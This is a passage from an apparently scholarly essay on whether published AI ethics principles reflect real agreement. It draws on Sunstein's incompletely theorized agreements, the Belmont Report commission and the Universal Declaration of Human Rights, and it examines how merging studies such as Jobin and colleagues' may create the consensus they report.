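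Companies can also use principles to avoid regulation when the principles are clear and everybody agrees on them. The makers of companion chatbots could all promise to refuse accounts to children under thirteen, and keep that promise, to persuade legislators that a stricter law is unnecessary. Regulation can itself be vague. Laws in many countries require people to take "reasonable care", and courts order those who don't to pay damages.

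The three claims also need different evidence. A careful reader can find vagueness in the document itself. Finding hidden disagreement requires putting the same cases to different signatories and comparing their answers. The claim about regulation depends on what companies intended, or on what legislators would have done without the principles. In Mittelstadt's mild version of that claim, companies' declarations give policymakers a reason not to pursue new rules. Tafani's *What's wrong with AI ethics narratives* goes much further, arguing that technology giants deliberately spread talk of AI ethics so that people would discuss how to correct biased systems instead of whether to ban them.

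Companies' intentions are hard to prove and probably differ. The European Union passed its AI Act after years of published AI principles, so the principles did not prevent regulation there, although they could have delayed or weakened it. Even if Tafani is right about the motives, a principle published for cynical reasons can still be clear.

### How well the replies work

Defenders of principles can point out that general terms are normal in important texts. The American constitution forbids "cruel and unusual punishments" without defining them, and few people think the ban is meaningless. Waldron gives a similar defence of "the rule of law", which the political theorist Judith Shklar had dismissed as an empty slogan. During the disputed presidential election of 2000, both sides in Florida constantly appealed to it. When Florida's secretary of state, who was a co-chair of George W. Bush's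 campaign, certified his victory, her supporters called it the rule of law because the law gave her the decision. Her critics called it the opposite because she was a partisan. Waldron thinks they were arguing about the real and very old question of how far law can be said to rule when an official has discretion.

This reply shows that contested terms are not meaningless, but it does not answer Mittelstadt's point about institutions. The Supreme Court's ruling ended the dispute in Florida. Courts also decide which punishments are cruel, and Dworkin's parent can tell the children when they have been unfair. Nobody has comparable authority to decide what a merged list of AI principles requires.

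Another reply is that contested concepts still have clear cases. If the care home used AI to turn footage of residents bathing into jokes for the staff, both managers would call it a violation of dignity. So a company cannot define the word however it likes, as Munn suggests it can. But the clear cases don't help with the imitation of the dead husband, and people can disagree about the core of a concept in everyday decisions as well as unusual ones.

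A third possibility is to agree on the vague principle now and specify it later. Mittelstadt accepts that principles need specification, but he argues that support for a principle doesn't carry over to the rules derived from it. The care home might go from "respect dignity" to "never deceive residents", and from there to a requirement that the chatbot say it is a machine at the start of every call. The manager who wanted to calm the resident agreed only to "respect dignity". Signing that principle gives her no reason to accept the other two, so each needs its own justification. Specifying the principle later therefore requires a new agreement, and without one the developer will probably make the choice alone.

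Mittelstadt doesn't conclude that people should abandon principles. He expects principled disagreements and welcomes them as signs of serious thought. He wants case studies of real systems that could serve as precedents, and he suggests licensing the developers of high-risk systems such as police facial recognition. This puts him fairly close to Seger, who also sees principles as the beginning of a long process. They differ mainly in how much they think a profession without medicine's institutions can achieve.

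Ratti (2025), in *Three Kinds of AI Ethics*, replies that critics often judge one kind of AI ethics by the goals of another. This is a fair answer to Munn's word "useless", since a list that helps diplomats start negotiating is useful even if an engineer can't write code from it. The reply is weaker for lists offered as practical guidance, such as the one by Floridi and Cowls.

The claim that shared principles hide disagreement therefore holds up better than the claim that they mean nothing. But Mittelstadt supports the first claim mainly by arguing about what contested concepts allow, and he doesn't measure how often people who share a principle would decide differently. The two managers, for example, disagree about what dignity is but could still run their care homes in almost the same way.

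## The view that agreement can be useful without being deep

The two managers who disagree about dignity could still agree that staff must never leave a resident lying in a wet bed. In *Political Conflict and Legal Agreement* (1994), the American legal scholar Cass Sunstein argued that law depends on agreements like this. He thought people who disagree about equality, liberty and property can share one legal system because they rarely have to settle those disagreements to decide a case.

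Sunstein calls the result an *incompletely theorized agreement*. To theorize a question completely, in his sense, a person would need a general theory and every step from it to a conclusion about the case. Hardly anyone manages this, so people who agree have usually left something open, which may be what their principle requires in practice or why they accept the conclusion.

### Leaving the application open, or the reasons

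People often agree on a general principle and leave its application open. Nearly everyone thinks murder is wrong, but people disagree about abortion. Sunstein thinks some constitutions were possible only because of agreements like this. Eastern European countries, for example, adopted constitutions full of abstract provisions after communism fell, and then argued sharply about what the provisions meant. American legislators have set up regulatory agencies in the same way, agreeing that rules should be "feasible" or provide "a margin of safety" and leaving officials to decide how much safety that meant.

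People can also agree on what to do in a particular case without agreeing on why. One person may want to save an endangered frog because she thinks people have duties to nature, another because the frog keeps its ecosystem stable, and a third because its skin might yield a medicine. All three can support a ban on draining its pond. Agreeing on an outcome still takes some reasoning, but the reasons can be modest. In one of Sunstein's examples, a court has ruled that an employer may not fire a worker for agreeing to do jury duty, and the next case concerns a worker fired for refusing to lie under oath. The judges can protect her too, on the principle that an employer may not require an employee to commit a crime, without a theory of what employers and workers owe each other.

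AI principle documents mostly leave open how their principles apply. An organisation can endorse "AI should be transparent" without having decided what a bank must tell a rejected loan applicant. Endorsers often leave the reasons open as well, since the OECD's members stress trust and The Public Voice stresses accountability. Sunstein also describes this combination, in which people agree on a moderately general principle but disagree about both the theory behind it and how it applies to particular cases.

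He saw more promise in agreement on outcomes for judges because of the work they do. A court has to say who wins. If three judges agree only that contracts should be fair, the two parties don't know who has to pay. Judges also have many cases and little time, and they must go on working with colleagues whose deepest convictions they may reject. A narrow reason lets them decide without attacking those convictions. It is also easier on the losers, who "lose a decision, but not the world" and may be able to use their own theory in a later case. Narrow reasons also let the law change as people's views do.

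Sunstein's best example is the commission that wrote sentencing guidelines for the American federal courts. Some people urged its seven members to rank crimes by how much punishment they deserved, but the members disagreed about the ranking. Others urged them to set the sentences that would best deter crime, but nobody had evidence linking small differences in punishment to the crime rate. So the commission started from the average sentences that judges had been imposing, and gave specific reasons when it departed from them. This produced guidelines all the members could work with. It may also have preserved whatever ignorance or prejudice had gone into the old sentences. Sunstein acknowledges this, and warns that agreement on a result doesn't make the result good.

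*Incompletely Theorized Agreements in Constitutional Law* (Sunstein, 2007) calls agreement on abstractions crucial to making constitutions, since people can agree to protect freedom of speech before they know every case that will arise. But *Incompletely Theorized Agreements* (Sunstein, 1995) describes people with a dispute to settle who move to something more particular when they disagree about an abstraction.

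Merging studies go in the opposite direction, towards more general principles. Floridi and Cowls used the broad heading of beneficence to cover both Montreal's sentient creatures and the IEEE's human beings. Someone following Sunstein's judges would have looked for agreement on something more specific, such as a minimum amount of space per hen on farms that use AI. Both organisations might well have accepted that rule, Montreal for the sake of the hens and the IEEE because crowded birds can pass diseases to people.

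### The commission behind the Belmont Report

Some first-hand evidence suggests that agreement on cases can be easier than agreement on principles. In 1974 the US Congress set up a National Commission to advise on the ethics of research on human subjects, including children and prisoners. Five of its eleven members were scientists, and the rest were lawyers, theologians and other non-scientists. The philosopher Stephen Toulmin worked on its staff. In *Equity and Principles*, Toulmin (1982) recalled that many onlookers had expected a confusion of rival opinions, and that one had joked about "matters of eternal principle decided by a six to five vote".

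The commissioners came close to agreement in almost every case, even on quite detailed recommendations, as long as they took one difficult class of cases at a time and compared it with clearer ones. To decide about taking blood from healthy five-year-olds for research, for instance, a group might start with measuring the children's height, which everyone accepts, and infecting them with a dangerous virus, which everyone rejects. It would then ask which of these a blood sample is more like. The commissioners disagreed when they explained which principles justified their conclusions. Catholics appealed to Catholic principles, humanists to humanist ones, and so on. Toulmin concluded that they were surer of their shared judgments than of the principles that supposedly supported them.

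Albert Jonsen, a bioethicist who was one of the commissioners, gives a similar account in *The Birth of the Belmont Report*. He says that the members believed in principles but "worked as casuists", that is, they reasoned from clear cases to harder ones.

Congress had also asked the commission to identify the basic ethical principles of research. The commission responded with *The Belmont Report* (1978), a short text with three principles: respect for persons, beneficence, and justice. Tom Beauchamp, the staff philosopher who drafted most of it, was also working out the four principles of medical ethics with Childress. In an interview with HHS, the US health department, Beauchamp estimated that the commissioners' discussions of the report in session would fill fewer than 100 pages of transcript. The commissioners put more effort into about sixteen other volumes on specific matters such as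 research on prisoners. Beauchamp kept checking his draft against those volumes to make sure the principles didn't contradict what the commission had already decided.

The principles still influenced the commissioners. Jonsen says that respect for persons dominated their reading from the start, and that they relied on it even when they allowed exceptions. Toulmin and Jonsen also became the best-known modern defenders of casuistry and later wrote a book about it that grew out of their time at the commission, so they may have remembered most clearly what fitted their theory. And the commissioners were eleven Americans who met every month for nearly four years. People who talk for that long may come to agree for reasons that have little to do with whether they discuss cases or principles.

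Still, the commission is an example of people with opposed philosophies agreeing on detailed rules. Its short list of principles became much more famous than its detailed volumes. According to HHS's *Belmont Report* page, the three principles remain the basis of the department's regulations, and 14 other federal departments and agencies adopted the same rules in 1991. But when Jonsen spoke to members of the boards that review research proposals, he found that many knew nothing about the Belmont Report and were working from the regulations. A merged list of AI principles resembles the Belmont Report without the detailed volumes or the regulations.

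### The Universal Declaration of Human Rights

The Universal Declaration of Human Rights is the usual example of a text that people with opposed philosophies adopted together. The UN General Assembly passed it in December 1948 by 48 votes to none, with eight abstentions. Jacques Maritain, a French Catholic philosopher, told a story about a meeting of a national commission of UNESCO, the UN's agency for education, science and culture. Someone there was astonished that champions of violently opposed ideologies had agreed on a list of rights. They replied that they agreed "on condition that no one asks us why".

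Many of the declaration's rights are general enough to leave their application open, although the reply makes it sound as if only the reasons for them were left open. Article 17 says that everyone has the right to own property "alone as well as in association with others", which a country of private businesses and a country of collective farms could both accept. When UN members wrote the two binding human rights treaties of 1966, they could not agree on a right to property, and neither treaty contains one. Maritain had expected this sort of trouble. In *Man and the State* (1951), he wrote that liberals and communists might write identical lists of rights but use them differently, because they would rank the rights by different values.

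The anthropologist Mark Goodale has challenged the stronger claim that thinkers from around the world shared the declaration's values. In 1947 UNESCO sent a questionnaire about human rights to scholars, writers and public figures, and a committee concluded from the replies that there was enough common ground for a declaration. Some scholars later treated the survey as evidence that human rights are universal. In archival research for *Letters to the Contrary* (2018), Goodale found that the replies came mostly from Europe and North America and that the survey had little influence on the people drafting the declaration. He also found that some respondents doubted the whole project. Gandhi, for example, answered that all rights come from duties well done.

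UNESCO had in effect carried out an early merging study when it collected differing texts and reported what they had in common. Goodale's work weakens the claim that UNESCO had discovered a worldwide philosophical consensus. It does less to weaken the view that shallow agreement is useful, because governments could vote for the declaration without waiting for philosophers, and later treaties and constitutions borrowed heavily from it. But much of Africa and Asia was under colonial rule in 1948 and had no vote, so even the agreement among governments was narrower than the word "universal" suggests.

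### Cooperation on AI policy

Seán ÓhÉigeartaigh and colleagues applied Sunstein's idea to AI in *Overcoming Barriers to Cross-cultural Cooperation in AI Ethics and Governance* (2020). They examined mistrust between Europe and North America on one side and East Asia on the other, and argued that it comes more from misunderstandings, and less from fundamental disagreements, than people usually suppose. To reduce these misunderstandings, they recommended translating important documents and exchanging researchers.

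They were also hopeful about cases where the disagreement is real. Countries don't need common standards in every area of AI, and they can sometimes agree on a practical question while disagreeing about the values behind it. In November 2024, Joe Biden and Xi Jinping agreed that people, not AI, should control the decision to use nuclear weapons. Their governments had very different views about privacy and free speech, but this agreement didn't depend on either. It is also more specific than most AI principles, since a government that let software launch a nuclear missile by itself would clearly have broken it. Other governments might find it hard to check, though.

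*Bridging the Gap* (Stix and Maas, 2021) proposed a similar approach to the division in AI policy between people who concentrate on present problems, such as biased algorithms, and those who concentrate on the risks from much more capable future systems. Stix and Maas thought both groups could support the same policies for different reasons. Someone worried about surveillance today might want to restrict AI tools that let governments shape what citizens see and believe, while someone focused on the long term might want the same restrictions because a future government could use such tools to lock in its values permanently. Stix and Maas also suggested joint work on military AI, disinformation and norms for publishing research that people could misuse.

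They recommend such agreements only when a disagreement looks hard to resolve soon and the practical problem is urgent. One of their models is the group of scientists who opposed anti-ballistic missile systems in the 1950s and 1960s. These scientists largely agreed on concrete policy goals and helped prepare the way for the 1972 treaty limiting these systems.

Stix and Maas acknowledge that shallow agreement has drawbacks. Partners who have never discussed their differences don't know where their agreement ends, so it may suddenly break down when the technology changes. Settling quickly on one policy may also cut short a discussion that would have led both sides to prefer another. The worst result, in their view, is a sloppy agreement on nothing more specific than "AI developers should ensure responsible AI development". People then have less reason to argue openly about the principle, and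 they still don't have a policy. Stix and Maas would prefer agreement on something like a certification scheme with named safety tests. By their standard, most merged lists are the wrong kind of incompletely theorized agreement, because they leave open the policies, which most need settling.

### Planning for permanent disagreement

Stix and Maas regard shallow agreement as a stopgap until people can examine their differences properly. In *Societal and technological progress as sewing an ever-growing, ever-changing, patchy, and polychrome*, Leibo, Vezhnevets and colleagues (2025), mostly researchers at Google DeepMind, doubt that such an examination would ever end. They reject what they call the Axiom of Rational Convergence, the assumption that rational people would eventually agree on a single ethics if they had enough time and information and were free from bias and coercion.

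Leibo and colleagues compare the assumption that everyone would converge under ideal conditions to Euclid's axiom about parallel lines. Geometers who replace that axiom get a different geometry that is just as consistent, and people can likewise think about AI safety without assuming convergence. The comparison shows at most that the assumption is optional. To cast doubt on it, Leibo and colleagues also cite research on disagreements that persist even when people have more education, information and time to think. This research can't refute a claim about ideal conditions, because nobody has ever been in them. But it is more relevant to people who write AI principles, because they have to deal with actual companies and citizens.

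On this account, diverse societies hold together through practical arrangements such as courts, legislatures and traffic laws. Drivers whose religions conflict stop at the same red light. Some people follow a rule they dislike because they think it was made through a legitimate process, and others because they fear punishment, benefit from the system or have always followed it.

Leibo and colleagues propose four design principles for AI:

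- *Contextual grounding*: systems should have information about their situation, such as the country they are in and the roles of the people they are talking to.
- *Community customization*: communities should be able to shape the norms of the systems they use, within limits set by the wider society.
- *Continual adaptation*: systems should keep learning from people's approval and disapproval.
- *Polycentric governance*: users, developers, platforms and regulators should each have some authority over what counts as appropriate.

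With these principles, one care home could let a chatbot imitate a resident's late husband and another could forbid it, without anyone having to settle what dignity means. This answer is attractive when each community's choices mainly affect its own members, but less so when they affect outsiders. Leibo and colleagues recognise this difficulty with the example of a religious baker who refuses to make a cake for a same-sex wedding. Similarly, two banks that decide who gets a mortgage in the same town can't simply each follow their own idea of fairness.

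Leibo and colleagues deny that their approach is relativism. They argue that although what people consider appropriate varies, researchers can still rigorously study how societies learn, adapt and resolve conflicts. They also accept that some norms are widely held, including the condemnation of war crimes. This reply is reasonable, but it means their plan needs some agreement, because somebody has to set the limits within which communities may customise their systems. In one arrangement they describe, the provider of the underlying model maintains the basic safety rules, which would give a lot of power to a few companies.

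### Who decides what the agreement left open

Every shallow agreement leaves points that somebody eventually has to settle, and Sunstein notes that much of this work falls to people who were not parties to the agreement. Judges and officials do it for a statute, but for an AI principle it is often done by the staff of the company whose conduct is in question. Suppose a bank and a consumer group both endorse transparency, and the bank then decides that a one-line notice is transparent enough. The consumer group's endorsement lends credibility to a decision that the group had no part in and might have opposed.

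Defenders can reply that leaving points open is often sensible. Legislators who want a margin of safety for a pesticide may not know how poisonous it is, so they should leave the exact limit to toxicologists who have measured its effects. The alternative to a vague text may also be no text at all, which would give the consumer group even less to appeal to. Both points are fair, but they depend on who applies the text and whether anyone can correct their decisions. A farmer or campaigner can challenge the toxicologists' limit in court, while the consumer group can only complain about the notice unless a law lets it do more.

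The National Commission, which left its three principles unranked, saw the difficulty and recommended a permanent Ethical Advisory Board to interpret them and take up the hardest questions. Two decades later, Jonsen complained that the board survived only as a neglected clause in the federal regulations. He also worried that when a text calls for balancing several principles, unscrupulous people will find exceptions that suit them. Toulmin told HHS in 2004 that the commissioners had been too easily satisfied with formulating the principles and had not thought enough about how to balance them.

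Beauchamp says the principles had equal weight on paper, but in the commission's deliberations respect for persons came first, because research can't go ahead without adequate consent, and justice came a distant third. This may be a good ranking, but the report didn't state it. Research reviewers at least had detailed regulations to limit their discretion, which a company interpreting a merged list on its own may not have. The reply to the objection therefore works for agreements that come with an accountable interpreter or detailed rules, but is much weaker for a list of principles alone.

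### Where the three views part

All three views can explain why so many organisations endorse the same words. They differ on four questions that evidence can help to answer.

Merging frameworks may create some of the agreement that researchers then report. Researchers could test this by working separately on the same documents. Their lists should be similar if the agreement is real, but should depend heavily on how broad they make the headings if the agreement is only in the wording. People who value shallow agreement can tolerate a list that researchers partly created, provided that organisations find it useful.

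The three views differ on what happens when people apply a merged text. Those who think the agreement is real expect the remaining disputes to be about details. Critics expect the original disagreements to come back as disputes about what the text means. On the third view, a lot depends on whether a court or similar body can settle those disputes.

The most direct way to test whether people who endorse the same stated principle decide cases alike is to give them the same cases. If Mittelstadt's argument is right, they will often decide differently. Toulmin's experience suggests that people may also decide alike while endorsing different principles. If both are true, whether people endorse the same list of principles would be a poor guide to whether they agree on cases.

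Seger hopes that vague agreement will become precise as people write guidance for one situation after another. Critics expect that supporters will drop out as the rules become more definite, or that the most powerful party will fill in the details. Those who defend shallow agreement need something in between, where the text holds its supporters together long enough for somebody to make it specific, and the people it affects can object to the result.

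## Does the method of merging create the agreement it reports?

A merging study can report agreement because organisations really agree, or because the researchers chose headings so broad that nearly every document fits under them. Readers can look for the difference in the best-known merging study, because Jobin and colleagues published the labels they had grouped under each heading.

### Eighty-four documents and eleven principles

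The researchers searched until April 2019, using four web pages that listed AI guidelines, six Google searches and the references in documents they had already found. One researcher tagged passages in 84 documents with short labels, and 1,180 of these labels concerned ethical principles. Two researchers then sorted those 1,180 labels into 13 categories and merged two of the categories into others that seemed close in meaning, which left 11 principles.

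| Principle | Documents (of 84) | Labels grouped under it |
|---|---|---|
| Transparency | 73 | explaining and interpreting systems, disclosure, communication, "showing" |
| Justice and fairness | 68 | equality, equity, inclusion, diversity, plurality, consistency, avoiding bias and discrimination, accessibility, access and distribution, reversibility, challenging a decision, redress, remedy |
| Non-maleficence | 60 | avoiding harm, safety, security, protection, precaution, prevention, bodily or mental integrity, non-subversion |
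| Responsibility | 60 | accountability, liability, acting with integrity |
| Privacy | 47 | private or personal information |
| Beneficence | 41 | benefits, well-being, peace, social good, the common good |
| Freedom and autonomy | 34 | choice, consent, liberty, self-determination, empowerment |
| Trust | 28 | trust |
| Sustainability | 14 | the natural environment, energy, resources |
| Dignity | 13 | dignity |
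| Solidarity | 6 | social security, cohesion |

No principle appeared in all 84 documents. The top five appeared in more than half, which Jobin and colleagues described as an emerging "global convergence". Half is a natural cut-off, but if they had required two thirds of the documents, privacy would have dropped out. At three quarters, only transparency and justice would have remained, and at nine tenths, no principle would have.

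Still, the method found transparency in 73 documents but solidarity in only 6, so it did not automatically produce agreement on every subject. The counts are a fairly good guide to which subjects the organisations thought worth raising.

Jobin and colleagues drew on the academic literature of ethics to name their headings, and four of the headings match the principles of medical ethics that Floridi and Cowls also used. A company's promise of secure software can be filed under "non-maleficence" even if the company never uses that word. So when two merging studies arrive at the same headings, some of the match may come from the researchers' education rather than the documents.

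Jobin and colleagues also compared the passages under each heading and found that organisations differed about what the principles mean, why they matter, which issues and people they apply to, and how to implement them. Most presented transparency as a way to reduce harm and improve AI, while others wanted it for legal reasons, to win trust or to support democracy. Data protection authorities and non-profits were the main advocates of audits, and most of those suggesting technical solutions were companies.

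The study's abstract reports both convergence on five principles and "substantive divergence" in how organisations interpret them. People who cite the study may mention only the convergence. *The User-first Approach to AI Ethics* (2025) cites Jobin and colleagues, among others, for the claim that consensus emerges when one analyses the frameworks as a whole, though it also reports criticisms of the frameworks.

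### Four ways to merge

Researchers who merge documents can keep everything, keep only what all the documents share, keep what most of them share, or group different demands under broad labels such as transparency. They often combine these methods. Jobin and colleagues, for example, first grouped demands under broad labels and then picked out the labels that most documents mentioned.

A merged framework that keeps every demand loses priority and consistency. Some organisations in Jobin and colleagues' corpus wanted larger and more varied datasets to reduce bias, while others wanted people to have more control over their own data. A hospital that accepted both demands would have to collect more records from minority patients and also let those patients refuse. A complete list of demands gives the hospital no way to decide what to do when too many of those patients refuse.

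Keeping only the principles that all the documents share is the safest way to claim agreement, but it loses every distinctive demand. No principle appears in all 84 of these documents, so the list would be empty. In general, adding documents can shorten such a list but never lengthen it.

Keeping only what most documents share loses minority positions, such as sustainability, dignity and solidarity in Jobin and colleagues' study. Rudschies, Schneider and Simon, in *Value Pluralism in the AI Ethics Debate*, object that this ranks principles by how often people mention them rather than by their ethical relevance. *Bridging Ethical Principles and Algorithmic Methods* (2025) merged the results of several merging studies, then added sustainability, dignity and solidarity to make the list more comprehensive. This may well be an improvement, but the researchers chose which principles to restore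 and could have chosen others.

### When majorities contradict themselves

Counting majorities can also produce a combined position that is inconsistent even though every contributor was consistent. Suppose three organisations have each taken a view on three statements:

- **P**: People whom an AI decision seriously harms should receive the reasons for it.
- **Q**: Being refused a loan is a serious harm.
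- **R**: People whom an AI system refuses a loan should receive the reasons.

R follows from P and Q together. A data protection authority accepts all three. A bankers' association accepts P but rejects Q and R. It thinks a refused loan is only an inconvenience, since the applicant can try another bank. A consumer group accepts Q but rejects P and R, because it wants a human to decide the case again and regards written reasons as a poor substitute.

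| | P | Q | R |
|---|---|---|---|
| Data protection authority | accepts | accepts | accepts |
| Bankers' association | accepts | rejects | rejects |
| Consumer group | rejects | accepts | rejects |
| Majority | accepts | accepts | rejects |

A researcher who kept whatever most of the three organisations accept would publish P and Q and leave out R. Readers of the merged list would then reasonably infer R, which two of the three reject.

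Philosophers call this the discursive dilemma. In *Aggregating Sets of Judgments*, List and Pettit (2004) explain that it illustrates a more general theorem they had proved earlier, that no procedure for combining judgments always gives consistent results while meeting a few minimal conditions. Roughly, the procedure must work for any consistent views the contributors might hold, treat all contributors alike, and decide every statement by the same rule.

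A researcher can avoid the contradiction by giving up one of these conditions. She could count support only for P and Q and derive R from them, and the applicant would get reasons. Or she could count support for R directly and ignore the rest, and the applicant would get no reasons. Both results are consistent, but the organisations' views don't determine which is right.

The dilemma affects the usual lists of AI principles less than this example suggests. Most principle documents don't address most questions, so a researcher rarely has a complete set of acceptances and rejections. Headings such as "fairness" and "privacy" are also too vague to contradict each other the way P, Q and the rejection of R do. The danger is greater when merging specific rules, and umbrella categories largely avoid it by leaving those rules out.

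### What umbrella categories hide

Suppose four organisations each publish one demand. A group of programmers wants companies to release their source code, a ministry wants people to be told when they are dealing with AI, a consumer group wants an explanation of each decision, and a data protection authority wants outside audits. A researcher who codes all four demands as "transparency" will report that all four organisations agree. If she codes them separately, she will report that each demand has the support of only one. A company could satisfy any one of these organisations without satisfying the other three.

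Both counts are correct, because all four organisations want outsiders to know more about AI (4 out of 4), but each asks companies to do something different (1 out of 4 for each request).

Transparency appears in 73 of the documents that Jobin and colleagues reviewed. But when they list what organisations want disclosed, they cite seven documents for the limitations of a system, four for how it uses data, three for source code and one for the fact that AI is in use. They cite ten for audits. These citations may be only a selection, so the true numbers could be higher, but nothing in the passage suggests that close to 73 documents support any single duty.

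The justice category combines demands that differ even more. Some organisations wanted accurate and varied training data to make systems less biased. Others wanted people to be able to appeal against a system's decisions or obtain a legal remedy, and a few wanted fair access to AI. These demands all concern unjust treatment, but meeting one does not meet the others. For example, a company that sells software for screening job applicants could balance its training data carefully and still give rejected applicants no way to appeal.

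Grouping documents under a broad category can even make opposite views look like agreement. Under responsibility, Jobin and colleagues cite a document from the software company Sage for the idea that AI should be held accountable in a human-like way. They also cite six documents, including one from the international trade union federation UNI Global Union, for the view that only humans can ultimately be responsible. Sage and the union federation disagree about who should answer for an AI system's decisions, yet both appear as supporters of responsibility. The trust category similarly includes organisations that want people to trust AI more and one that warns against trusting it too much.

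### Are the documents independent?

Agreement among 73 organisations on transparency would be good evidence of a widely shared concern if each had arrived at it separately, but much weaker evidence if many had copied it from one another.

Some of the 84 documents have common origins. The AI Now Institute, a research centre in New York, issued three of them. The IEEE, IBM, Intel and Microsoft issued two each. Google and its sister company DeepMind appear separately, and both were founding members of the Partnership on AI, whose tenets are also on the list. France's data protection authority wrote one document and helped write another, a declaration by an international conference of privacy commissioners.

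The corpus also includes part of a merged framework. In 2018, Floridi and others published an earlier version of the five principles through a project called AI4People. Jobin and colleagues coded AI4People's action points and all six documents from which it had derived its principles.

The repeated issuers make little difference to the most common principles. If only one document from each of the five were counted, the corpus would shrink from 84 to 78. Even if all six discarded documents had mentioned transparency, its share would fall only from 87 to 86 per cent. Influence between different organisations is harder to correct for. Jobin and colleagues found 17 documents by following references in others, and 27 through the four web pages. Two of those pages belonged to the Future of Life Institute, which had issued the Asilomar principles. Both methods tend to find documents whose authors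 knew of one another's work.

Researchers can test directly for borrowed text. *U.S. State Guidance on AI in K-12 Education* (2026) compared the AI guidance that American states give their schools. It counted the exact phrases of five, eight and ten words that pairs of documents shared, and used software to find sentences with nearly the same meaning. One of its examples of copying involves guidance from West Virginia and Utah and a template from TeachAI, an initiative that helps education authorities write such policies. Counting TeachAI, West Virginia and Utah as three separate supporters of a principle would partly mean counting the template three times.

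School guidance is a different kind of document from a company's principles, so the example doesn't show how much copying there was among the 84 documents. Jobin and colleagues removed duplicate documents but did not adjust for shared passages. Copying is also compatible with agreement, since officials in Utah may have read the template carefully and decided that it was right. Borrowed text weakens the claim that organisations discovered the same principles independently, but it doesn't show whether they believe what they copied.

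### Whose documents count

Of the 84 documents, 20 came from the United States and 14 from the United Kingdom, together 40 per cent. Another 19 came from European Union institutions or other EU countries. India, Singapore, South Korea and the United Arab Emirates had one each. Africa and South America were represented only through international organisations.

Part of this came from the search, which covered only documents in the languages Jobin and colleagues spoke (English, German, French, Italian and Greek). A Brazilian document available only in Portuguese would not have qualified. They acknowledge that the corpus may lean towards English, and they warn that richer countries are shaping the debate. Readers can't tell from their data whether solidarity, for example, would still have come last in a corpus with more documents from Africa and South America. They found convergence among organisations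 mostly in North America and Europe, with a few in Asia, so "global convergence" is too strong a phrase.

Which principles appear to be shared also depends on who issued the documents. Rudschies and colleagues coded 40 guidelines from 2016 to 2019, of which 14 came from public bodies, 14 from experts and 12 from companies. Freedom appeared in 71 per cent of the public documents, 64 per cent of the expert ones and none of the company ones, or 47.5 per cent overall. If the sample had included nine company documents instead of twelve, freedom would have passed 50 per cent and might have counted as common ground.

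| Principle | Public bodies | Experts | Companies | All 40 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Non-discrimination and fairness | 92.9% | 78.6% | 75% | 82.5% |
| Explainability | 92.9% | 85.7% | 50% | 77.5% |
| Freedom | 71.4% | 64.3% | 0% | 47.5% |
| Democracy and rule of law | 71.4% | 42.9% | 8.3% | 42.5% |
| Ability to contest decisions | 50% | 57.1% | 8.3% | 40% |
| Sustainability | 57.1% | 35.7% | 16.7% | 37.5% |
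| Dignity | 42.9% | 50% | 0% | 32.5% |

Rudschies and colleagues suggest that companies preferred principles for which laws or technical fixes already existed, such as privacy and non-discrimination. The complete absence of freedom as a principle may mean less than it seems to, because five of the twelve companies referred to human rights in general, which include freedom. With only twelve documents, each company accounts for more than eight percentage points.

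A broad category can also hide differences between documents. Nine of the twelve companies mentioned non-discrimination and fairness, but only one mentioned people's ability to contest a decision, compared with 15 of the 28 public and expert documents. Jobin and colleagues' justice category includes both ideas, so a company that promises unbiased data and a public body that wants a right of appeal appear to agree, although the company may never have accepted appeals.

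### Counting again with 436 documents

The largest published analysis of AI ethics documents is only partly independent of earlier studies. In *Mapping AI Ethics*, Gornet, Delarue and colleagues (2024) started from 730 documents and kept 436 that were freely available, in English, about AI ethics, and prescriptive. They included only documents that an earlier study or collection had listed, so their set contains 73 of Jobin and colleagues' documents, 32 of Fjeld and colleagues', and all six of Floridi and Cowls's. Any bias in how earlier researchers found their documents probably carried over.

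Gornet and colleagues searched these texts with software, using Jobin and colleagues' labels as keywords, and got a different ranking of the principles. Trust, eighth in the earlier study, came first, with 279 documents. Transparency came second, with 257. Sustainability rose from ninth to third, with 159, while justice and fairness fell from second to eighth, with 78.

In the same paper, Gornet and colleagues report that some form of the word "fair" appears in 72 per cent of the documents, or about 314 of them, so organisations don't seem to have lost interest in fairness. They also report 106 documents for the privacy theme, although the word "privacy" appears in 305. Since the documents are the same, the counting rules must explain most of the difference. A keyword search for "environment", for example, would count "the regulatory environment", which a human reader can recognise as unrelated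 to sustainability.

How loosely researchers match headings matters just as much when they compare merging studies. Gornet and colleagues found privacy, transparency, fairness, accountability and safety in every merging study they reviewed. Rudschies and colleagues compared four merged lists and found only justice and fairness in all of them. The two teams did not compare exactly the same studies, but they also matched headings differently. Gornet and colleagues noted that responsibility and accountability have different meanings, but treated them as one theme because they were trying "to group together rather than separate". They also counted non-maleficence as including safety.

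They then used software to cut the texts into 40-word segments and group words that tended to occur together. Technical documents formed one large group, with descriptive words such as "used" and "often". Regulatory documents formed another, with "must" and "shall". A third group, on business and innovation, discussed AI in terms of strategies and competitive advantage. The word "transparency" was common in all three. However, texts on explainable AI used a specialised technical vocabulary and hardly discussed regulation, and texts on regulation lacked the vocabulary of business.

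This is some evidence that people use the same heading in different discussions, although people who use different words can still want the same thing. For example, an engineer and a lawyer would describe a car's brakes very differently, but both would want them to work.

### From 154 obligations to 12 controls

A crosswalk is a table that matches the requirements of one framework to those of another. It usually compares detailed requirements instead of headings, so it should lose less than a merging study does. *UGAF-ITS* (Butt, Iqbal and Iqbal, 2026) presents a crosswalk for transport systems that use AI in vehicles, roadside equipment and central computers. It takes 55 requirements from ISO/IEC 42001 (an international standard for managing AI), 37 from the EU's AI Act, and 62 from a voluntary framework by NIST, the American standards agency. It reduces these 154 requirements to 12 "unified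 controls", such as data quality, human oversight and incident response.

The rules for merging are unusually careful. Two obligations can merge only if they require the same action on the same object. Checking a dataset for completeness and checking it for unfair bias are different actions on the same object, so they became separate controls. If meeting one obligation always means meeting another, the control takes the stricter one. For example, the ISO standard's documentation requirement is general, while the AI Act specifies what the documentation must contain, so the control follows the AI Act. If neither obligation covers the other, the control includes both.

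Butt and colleagues say that this preserves a link from every control back to the clauses behind it. A company can therefore look up what the AI Act itself requires instead of relying on the summary. They also kept some requirements that had no counterpart elsewhere, such as the AI Act's permission to process sensitive personal data to detect bias. These steps avoid much of the damage that umbrella categories do. However, Butt and colleagues excluded 18 items before merging. Eight concerned the work of outside bodies and procedures such as certification, and ten concerned an organisation's profile and its engagement with stakeholders.

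They conclude that their method produces "genuine harmonization", because each of the 12 controls draws on all three frameworks. This test was unlikely to show anything else, since a single requirement from each framework is enough to pass. The control for suppliers, for instance, rests on one obligation from the ISO standard, one from the AI Act and four from NIST. The test would have failed only if a framework had contained nothing on one of the 12 subjects, so passing it shows that all three cover the same subjects.

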